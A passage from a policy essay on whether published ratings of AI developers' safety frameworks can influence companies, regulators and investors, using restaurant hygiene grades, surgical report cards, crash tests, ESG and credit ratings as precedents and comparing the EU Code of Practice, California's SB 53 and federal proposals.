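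The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, mostly because the scoring rules changed. Jin and Leslie estimated that two rule changes added 8.1 and 2.3 points, while compulsory posting of the grade cards added 4.4. AI grades are also hard to compare over several years, because both main raters have changed their criteria.

Suspiciously many restaurants also scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought that inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to help restaurants that had just missed an A. They therefore turned to hospital admissions, which didn't depend on inspectors, and found that compulsory cards had reduced hospitalisations for foodborne illness by 20%.

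Nearly thirty jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the paper came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified.

### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader began to question the finding while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They noticed that hospitalisations for foodborne illness were too rare and erratic for them to reliably detect even a 20% effect. To understand how Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009, except for one year they couldn't recover. They also collected the illness reports that California requires from doctors and laboratories.

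The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California a few years before the cards. The main cause appeared to be contamination at one large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. In 1998, the year the cards arrived, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

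Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak largely did not reach. Ho and colleagues applied the same statistical model to the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. They found an equally large apparent effect, even though none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

They also found a flaw in the model. The usual way to isolate an effect like this is to compare changes in several groups. Researchers take the change in foodborne hospitalisations in Los Angeles and subtract the change in a comparison area. They then do the same for other digestive disorders, which grade cards shouldn't affect, and subtract that result as well:

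Effect = (Los Angeles foodborne − comparison foodborne) − (Los Angeles other − comparison other)

Using the rest of Southern California for comparison, and measuring changes in logarithms, where −0.19 is a fall of about 17%, the sum is:

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

In other words, the cards had no visible effect. But the original model had forced foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders to follow the same trend in the comparison area, although one was falling and the other rising. With the same comparison area, it replaces both trends with a middling −0.05:

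(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

That looks like a fall of about a quarter. (With unrounded figures, the two answers are 0.02 and −0.28.)

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospitalisations had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the benefits of the cards might have spread to neighbouring counties.

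*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) found it implausible that grading caused the drop in illness. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually. But the model detected an effect of the same size across the region within the first three months. The egg ranch explains this pattern far better than grading does.

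Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. The Los Angeles case is therefore still good evidence that customers care about grades and that restaurants respond by getting higher scores, but it is no longer good evidence that fewer people fell ill.

Research on other cities is mixed. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that supports grading, and reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. More As could again partly reflect lenient inspectors. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that grading fell well short of its promise. New York's inspectors differed so much that Ho considered the grades unreliable.

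Where people see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested the effect of displaying hygiene scores on the review site. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. AI raters publish their grades on their own websites, which buyers must think to visit.

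### Heart surgery report cards

New York began publishing death rates for bypass surgery at each hospital in December 1990 and for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. Early studies, mostly of New York, credited these report cards with large improvements in care.

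In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected that some of the improvement came from surgeons turning away the sickest patients. A state can adjust only for what appears in its records, and a surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

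An invented example shows how a surgeon's published death rate can improve while more patients die. Suppose she sees 100 patients, of whom 80 have a 1% chance of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% chance, and the records don't capture the difference. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If she turns away the 20 sickest, her expected rate drops to 1%. But if those 20 have a 15% chance of dying without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises to 3.8.

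To avoid this problem, Dranove and colleagues looked at all elderly Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little opportunity to choose these patients. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

The report cards did some good. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But surgeons also shifted bypass operations from sicker patients to healthier ones. Hospitals gave some severely ill patients less effective treatments that did not count towards the report cards, according to a University of Bristol summary of Dranove and colleagues' paper. Costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the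 sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

AI developers choose which dangers to list and which tests to run, much as healthcare providers can choose which patients to accept. A company that publishes an alarming test result gives critics more to quote than one that never ran the test, so companies may be tempted to avoid such tests. Raters can reduce this temptation by giving low marks for missing evidence, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do. They can do much less about a company that lists only the dangers it already knows how to handle.

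Money was only part of the reason surgeons responded to report cards. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, studied information in Pennsylvania's report cards that was new to surgeons but did not affect patient demand. Surgeons responded to it four times as strongly as they did to profit incentives, apparently because many of them wanted to be good at their job. A poor grade could similarly influence an AI company by embarrassing the staff who write its safety framework, even if no customer ever reads it. But unlike surgeons, who control their own operations, safety researchers usually can't decide when a model is released.

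### Crash tests

Car manufacturers have shown that a company can improve its rating by fixing only what a test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation that car insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many models did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them. When the institute later tried the same crash on the passenger's side, some cars with good ratings did much worse, because their manufacturers had reinforced only the driver's side. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side too.

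The improvement was real for drivers, but narrower than buyers might have assumed. The institute could discover and correct the problem because it crashes the cars itself, whereas SaferAI has no comparable test it can run.

Leslie raised the same concern about extending grades beyond restaurants. He warned that American health insurers might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Nearly every diner wants a clean kitchen, but he noted that one person may want the cheapest insurer and another the best care at any price, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to both.

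### How far AI developers meet the conditions

Grades seem to work best when they track something people can measure. Los Angeles inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, and researchers could count pounds of toxic emissions to see whether rated companies polluted less. AI raters can use benchmarks to measure some current harms, but they have no similar measure for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence that a company's safeguards work, since such attacks would be rare even if the safeguards were poor.

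Customers must be able to switch and have a reason to. A diner can walk to the restaurant next door, and has a strong reason to because he is the one who would get food poisoning. Businesses can often change AI models too, but most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so a business that chose the safest developer would get only a tiny share of the benefit. Customers therefore put much less pressure on AI developers than on restaurants. Employees may put more pressure on developers than customers do, as Stelling and colleagues expect, because skilled researchers can move to a rival and some care about safety for its own sake. The restaurant and surgery studies can't settle this, since they measured customers, patients and surgeons rather than recruitment.

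The successful grades also had the backing of a public authority. Los Angeles inspectors could enter any kitchen, and the county closed restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row. KLD had no such powers, but even its ratings seem to have worked better in highly regulated industries, perhaps because companies there have more to lose from a bad reputation with officials. AI developers face only some of this regulatory pressure, because California's SB 53 holds them to their own frameworks and not to a rater's standard.

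AI ratings therefore have more in common with KLD's ratings than with the cards in restaurant windows. The KLD studies give raters some reason to hope that companies will respond, particularly those with poor grades and cheap ways to improve. Many AI developers fit that description, and internal audit is an obvious place for them to start. But Sharkey and Bromley could check the effect of KLD's ratings against emissions, a measure independent of KLD's judgment. If an AI developer's score rises after it rewrites its framework, the score alone doesn't show whether the company has become safer.

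## How policymakers can use ratings

Officials can use a rating even if no company responds to its grade. For example, they could pass a law requiring internal audits, which a company couldn't ignore as safely as a low mark. Stelling and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the scores to check frameworks against legal requirements and to find gaps that need new rules. A regulator with few staff could also use the scores to decide which company to inspect first.

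The value of each use depends on the law, because safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on laws that require developers to publish and implement a safety framework.

### The law in late 2026

The EU's rules are the most detailed. They apply to developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. These developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories promise to write a framework in which they justify how much risk they will accept, describe the safeguards for each tier of risk and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. But they need only publish a summary,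 and only "as necessary", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta hasn't signed, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

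California's SB 53 requires less but makes more of it public. Its full requirements apply to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

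California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 and RAISE with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. Both state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, a condition the federal draft left out. The draft could also have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

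Ratings can cover harms that these state laws leave out. Thousands of small harms spread over a year would not meet the single-incident test, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could still mark a company down for them in the "current harms" category.

### Finding gaps and choosing what to require

SaferAI's scores for single criteria are more useful to a legislator than its overall percentages, because they show what all the rated companies leave out. For example, all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. That gap matters more now that the White House wants companies to bring in auditors and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.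 An official following up the agreement could ask each company whether it will be able to edit or suppress what its auditors write.

Legislators can't tell from a low score whether a legal requirement would work. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have yet to adopt existing practices in governance, while risk analysis still needs new methods. The median company scored zero for having a management committee on risk, but G42 scored 90% for a board that includes its head of technology risk and its general counsel. A law could require such a committee now. But methods for stating a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity may not exist yet, so if a law required a precise figure, companies would probably make one up. Legislators might achieve more by funding research on these methods or requiring companies to explain how they decide what risk is acceptable.

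Policymakers should also be careful about treating one company's promise as proof that a requirement is practical. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta has the best score. The leaders may be able to learn from smaller developers, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to carry it out. A legislator who wants to know whether annual outside audits are workable should ask G42, which promises them, whether it has had one and how it went.

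### Tracing one gap through two laws

Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on finding previously unknown risks, and the other four scored 10%. For this score, SaferAI looks mainly for open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed set of harms in mind. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, but the current version has nothing equivalent.

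The EU Code does require companies to look beyond a fixed list. Measure 2.1 sets out the process:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that its model could pose, starting from broad types of risk in an appendix. It must consider accidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and warnings from the AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks from this model.
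4. It adds the risks that the Code specifies for every signatory.

A company that considered only the specified risks would therefore not meet the Code's requirements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must go through the wider risk management process whenever they make a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model.

Even so, a zero from SaferAI doesn't show that a company has broken its promise. The Code's process starts from known types of risk, while SaferAI wants an open-ended search. A framework also needs only a "high-level description" of the company's processes, and the detail may be in documents that SaferAI never sees. Some of the frameworks are also older than the Code, such as Anthropic's, which dates from May 2025, two months before the Code came out. The AI Office could treat the zero as a reason to ask the company for its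 list of candidate risks and its reasons for rejecting any of them.

California's law has no such requirement. The ten topics in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* include danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the response to serious incidents, but not the search for new kinds of risk. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have done one of three things:

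- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring this practice in the first of its ten topics, under which a company must describe how it incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices". But it would be hard to argue that the industry has reached a consensus on a practice that all twelve frameworks lack, so a company could score zero for it and still comply fully with SB 53. The Attorney General therefore has nothing to enforce on the basis of SaferAI's finding, but California's legislators could use it as a reason to add an eleventh topic.

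The same comparison is possible for other criteria.

| Subject | SaferAI's finding | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown risks | Eight companies at 0%, four at 10% | Look beyond the specified risks | No duty |
| Risk tolerance | All companies below 25% | State and justify what counts as acceptable risk | Describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Stopping work | No company above 50% | Decide whether to proceed according to whether the risk is acceptable | Review risks and safeguards when deciding on deployment |
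| Responsibility for risk | Median of 0% for an executive risk officer | Define responsibilities at every level | Describe internal governance |

Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and suggest that later work could match the two. This would help regulators a great deal, because they can't tell from an overall score of 34% whether a company complies with any particular requirement. The score mixes practices that the law requires with practices that it doesn't require but SaferAI would like to see.

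### Deciding whom to inspect first

The AI Office may not have enough people to examine every developer closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office would monitor concerns raised by national regulators and EU citizens. A rating with quotations attached could be a good way to raise such a concern.

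California has even fewer ways to check frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more positive and describe the law as "trust but verify", an approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and government bodies can check what they say. SB 53 gives the state incident reports and confidential summaries of some risk assessments, but it doesn't provide for regular inspections. The critics seem closer to the truth about checking whether companies keep to their frameworks, and Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its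 capacity for evaluation.

In the EU, it would make sense for the AI Office to first check companies that score low on elements the Code requires. The office can read their unredacted frameworks to see whether those elements are really missing.

In California, a company that has published a framework on the ten topics breaks the law mainly by not following it. Starting with the lowest scores could therefore be a mistake, because a company with a vague framework has little to violate, while one with a high score has probably made more firm promises. The Attorney General's staff could instead start with the criteria on which a company scored well, because SaferAI has already picked out the relevant sentences, and check whether the company has kept its promises.

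Policymakers might find omissions like one at xAI. The company's framework promised to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. SB 53 had not yet passed, but California could now investigate a similar omission as a possible violation of the law.

This way of choosing targets has an obvious drawback, because it puts the most pressure on the companies that promised the most.

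### What companies write once a promise is enforceable

A company's lawyers now have a reason to take promises out of its framework. "We will pause development" could lead to a fine in California, while "we may pause development" probably couldn't. SaferAI gives the first version more credit, so a company that removes the promise to reduce its legal risk could get a lower rating.

Companies can also keep their compliance document separate from their main safety policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. If California treats only the compliance document as Anthropic's legal framework, some of the promises behind the company's leading score may not be enforceable under SB 53. Raters could score both documents, and officials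 could use the difference to see how much of its public commitment a company is willing to have enforced.

Some evidence suggests that legal deadlines have also made frameworks longer. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. A law like SB 53 would encourage long frameworks with weak commitments, because it makes companies write about each topic but lets them choose how much to promise. Singer and colleagues say that California now has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. SaferAI's checklists could be a starting point.

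The laws make some of the raters' work easier. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" without explaining why. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. The EU Code requires a changelog that says how and why the framework changed. Raters can judge these explanations if companies make them public.

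Published frameworks may still be incomplete because SB 53 lets companies remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify what they removed. Raters can't easily tell a missing safeguard from a redacted one, but the AI Office can, at least for companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter.

### The three federal proposals

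Three proposals before Congress are more ambitious, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much work they would leave for raters.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent organisations to verify companies' safety. Ratings could matter most under this bill, because officials would need some outside idea of good practice to judge what the verifiers accept.
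- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers. Approval would concern a particular model, so a rating could still show how well the company had planned for the next one.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them. A rater could tell these evaluators little about a company, but could compare the government's standards with the best commitments that companies have already made.

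Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials would still depend largely on companies' frameworks, state laws and whatever outside checks exist.

### Official use so far

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that some developers' reporting isn't consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. Raters had also argued this, so the findings were a natural place to cite a rating. The legislators instead referred to the governor's report on frontier AI and to testimony at legislative hearings. They may have read ratings as well, but the law doesn't cite any.

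Specialists in regulation have had the chance to see SaferAI's ratings, which the regulatory news service MLex covered in *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find*. But press coverage doesn't show that any official has used the ratings to make a decision.

The influence of official standards on ratings is easier to document than the reverse. In 2023, researchers graded six companies against the British government's list of good practices, and the Future of Life Institute now includes a company's position on the EU Code among its indicators.

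### The danger of relying on private scores

Officials who rely on a rating may be enforcing a judgment they can't check. A company can't appeal a non-profit's grade in court the way it can appeal a regulator's decision. Financial regulators had a related problem when they wrote private credit ratings into their rules.

This objection applies more to the Future of Life Institute's rating than to SaferAI's, the other main rating. A civil servant can check the reasoning behind SaferAI's scores, but not the individual grades that the institute averages. The institute also grades companies on how they respond to proposed AI laws, so a regulator who used its overall grade to choose whom to inspect would, to some extent, favour companies that had supported the regulator's own rules.

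Defenders of ratings can reply that a score may help officials decide what to check without settling whether a company has complied. For example, if a company scores zero on finding unknown risks, the AI Office could ask it for the list that the Code requires. The zero no longer matters if the company produces a good list, and if it has no list, the AI Office can act on that without citing the score. This reply seems right, and it suggests that a law should not require a minimum grade from a private rater.

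Even if inspectors use a rating only to decide where to look, they will miss what it misses. An inspector working through SaferAI's scores would never reach Mistral, which has signed the EU Code but has no published framework. If Mistral's models are advanced enough for the Code's safety chapter to apply, it must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, whether or not it publishes one. The AI Office can check for itself whether it has received that framework.

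## How investors can use ratings, and the precedent of credit ratings

Developers need huge sums to train their models, so investors may have influence over them that customers lack. An investor who takes a poor rating seriously can refuse to hold the developer's shares, demand a higher return for holding them, or buy them and press its managers to improve. How well each works depends on how the developer raises money and who controls its shareholder votes.

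### Refusing to invest, or selling

An investor's refusal to buy shares hurts a company most when the company is selling new ones. Once the shares trade on an exchange, investors buy them from each other and the company gets none of the money.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares. Investors showed no reluctance to buy. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

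Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index probably had little to do with this. SpaceX, xAI's owner, had raised $75 billion in June even though xAI got a D in the 2025 Index. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh within weeks, according to Axios.

Shareholders in the bigger technology companies can't sell only the AI part, so someone who dislikes Google DeepMind's safety framework would have to give up Google's search and advertising business as well. Index funds can't choose which companies to hold, because they buy whatever is in the index. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects such funds to give many Americans a stake in Anthropic through their retirement plans. Axios predicted in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that most institutional investors would in effect hold all the big AI companies together. Active fund managers can avoid AI companies,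 but those in the EU have put a larger share of their money into AI-driven companies since 2023, according to ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025).

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 but said the listing might take a while, because some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre complains that private AI start-ups escape the usual shareholder oversight. They do escape public shareholder campaigns, but a fund negotiating a large private investment can ask for confidential documents before it pays. The fund could use a rating to decide which documents to ask for.

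### Demanding a higher return

If some investors avoid a company, others have to hold more of its shares, and they may want a lower price to do so. A lower price means a higher expected return for the buyer and a higher cost of capital for the company.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated how large this effect could be. It depends on how much of the world's money avoids the targeted companies, how large those companies are in the economy, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. If the shares move closely with the market, other investors can hold more of them with little extra risk, so they require only a slightly higher return. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that the effect is too small to change what companies invest in. They estimated that socially minded investors would need to hold more than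 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by over one percentage point.

A tenth of a percentage point would therefore be a generous guess for a poor safety rating. On a share sale of $80 billion, that comes to:

$80 billion × 0.1% = $80 million a year

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The penalty would cost such a company less than half a day's revenue each year. Delaying an important model by two weeks for extra safety tests could easily cost more.

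The effect on the share price looks larger. A simple formula values a share at next year's payout divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If investors require a 10% return and expect 5% growth, the divisor is 5%. Raising the required return to 10.1% makes the divisor 5.1%, and the price falls by about 2%. Founders and employees who own shares might care about a 2% fall, but they would struggle to notice it among larger price moves. Anthropic's shares, for example, lost about 13% between the opening and the close of their first day.

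A developer with plenty of cash can also wait for investors to change their minds. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, though he counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Unless the company's earnings cover those commitments, it will need investors again.

### Evidence from environmental and social ratings

Many investors already buy ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* found that after MSCI, one of the largest providers, downgraded a company, funds with an ESG strategy held less of it, and after an upgrade they held more. Downgraded companies' shares also did worse over the long run, while share prices responded more slowly and weakly to upgrades.

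The companies changed much less. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant effect on capital spending, and companies adjusted their conduct only in governance. This is discouraging if one hopes investors will make AI developers build better safeguards. But governance is also where SaferAI found the most practices that developers could copy from each other, so a similar response in AI would still be useful.

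These results are less hopeful than the studies of KLD, whose ratings seem to have led companies to pollute less. Both can be true if KLD's ratings worked mainly through embarrassment and fear of regulators, rather than by raising companies' cost of capital. Azarmsa and Shapiro's *The Market for ESG Ratings* describes the evidence linking ESG ratings to social outcomes, and to financial performance, as very mixed. ESG raters also often disagree about the same company, which makes it harder for investors to act together.

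### Votes and questions

Berk and van Binsbergen advise socially minded investors to keep their shares and use their votes. But at Anthropic, those votes have very little influence. The company has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
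| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

(The fifth is Class E.) Anthropic's filing warns people who buy Class A shares that their votes will usually not affect the result. The one exception is that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their Class F share, it follows the split among the Class A votes, which would give outsiders a say.

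A rater who wants to influence Anthropic might do better to write to the trustees, who choose most of the directors and don't depend on shareholders to keep their seats. Mowshowitz doubts even this would help, because he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Investors have little financial reason to refuse such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points.

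The founders of Meta and Alphabet also hold most of the votes, 60.8% and 52.9% respectively, with less than 20% of the economic value. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that a proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee formal responsibility for AI won only 3.7% of the vote. It would be easy to blame the founders. But if they all voted against it and everyone else voted too, the outsiders had 47.1% of the votes, and the support among them was:

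3.7 ÷ 47.1 = about 8%

The same calculation for a proposal to end Alphabet's unequal voting rights, which won 31.2% of the vote, gives about 66% support among outside investors. They were willing to oppose the founders on voting rights, but mostly not on AI oversight. Glass Lewis suggests investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. It also thinks some may have worried that audit committees already have too much to do.

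Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. In 2024, more than half of the independent votes at Meta went to a proposal about AI-generated misinformation, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). Some proposals never reach a vote. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve, and four of them still made the ballot. In 2026, when the American securities regulator had stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none made the ballot.

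Investors sometimes back shareholder proposals that they expect to fail. In June 2026, Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported one that asked Alphabet to report on how governments might misuse its products. Fortune (2026) reported that investors didn't think it would pass but hoped the pressure would lead to a proper review. Private meetings with managers may matter more than the vote, and SaferAI's scores could make those meetings more productive. For example, a large shareholder could ask why Google DeepMind's framework no longer names its safety councils.

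### Whether investors have used safety ratings

Public examples of an investor acting on an AI safety rating are hard to find. Financial news does report the grades; Asianet Newsable, for example, printed the 2025 Index grades next to Alphabet's and Meta's stock symbols. But the shareholder proposals of 2026 relied on other evidence.

*Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* contains the full text of the audit committee proposal at Alphabet. It is in the resolution database of PRI, a UN-backed investor network. The shareholders said that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had already made a board committee responsible for AI. They also cited a lawsuit that Alphabet had settled with its shareholders, and the company's removal of civil and human rights from two committees' duties in October 2025. They didn't mention SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute,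 although a low governance score from either would have supported their argument.

A second proposal at Alphabet, on misinformation, relied on tests of Google's models. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026) says the proposal cited research in which Google's AI search summaries spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. The proposal's text, published by ICCR, a shareholder coalition, also cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that one of Google's image models produced false claims every time testers asked for them. Investors may find such tests more useful than a grade for a company's paperwork, because a false claim about a named brand can lead directly to a lawsuit.

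Anthropic had good reason to advertise its first place if it thought investors cared. In its filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz, who read it closely, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company.

### How credit ratings became part of the financial system

Credit ratings show what can happen when investors do rely on a rating. In 1909 John Moody began selling investors a manual that graded the bonds of American railroads by how likely the railroads were to repay them. IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings*, an opinion piece by a partner in a scoring business, offers this as a model for AI. The comparison leaves out that a bondholder who ignored a poor grade risked his own money, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no shares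 in the developer.

Regulators soon began to use the grades. In 1936 American banking authorities barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals, and rules for insurers and pension funds later relied on ratings too. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the grades of a few recognised agencies into its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. Many investors could now buy a bond only if it had a good grade, whether or not they trusted the agency.

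In the early 1970s, the credit rating agencies began charging the companies they rated instead of the investors who used the ratings, a business model called issuer-pays. Investors could photocopy a ratings manual instead of buying it. The collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had also made lenders nervous, so borrowers were willing to pay for a rating that reassured them. Economists still disagree about which cause mattered most.

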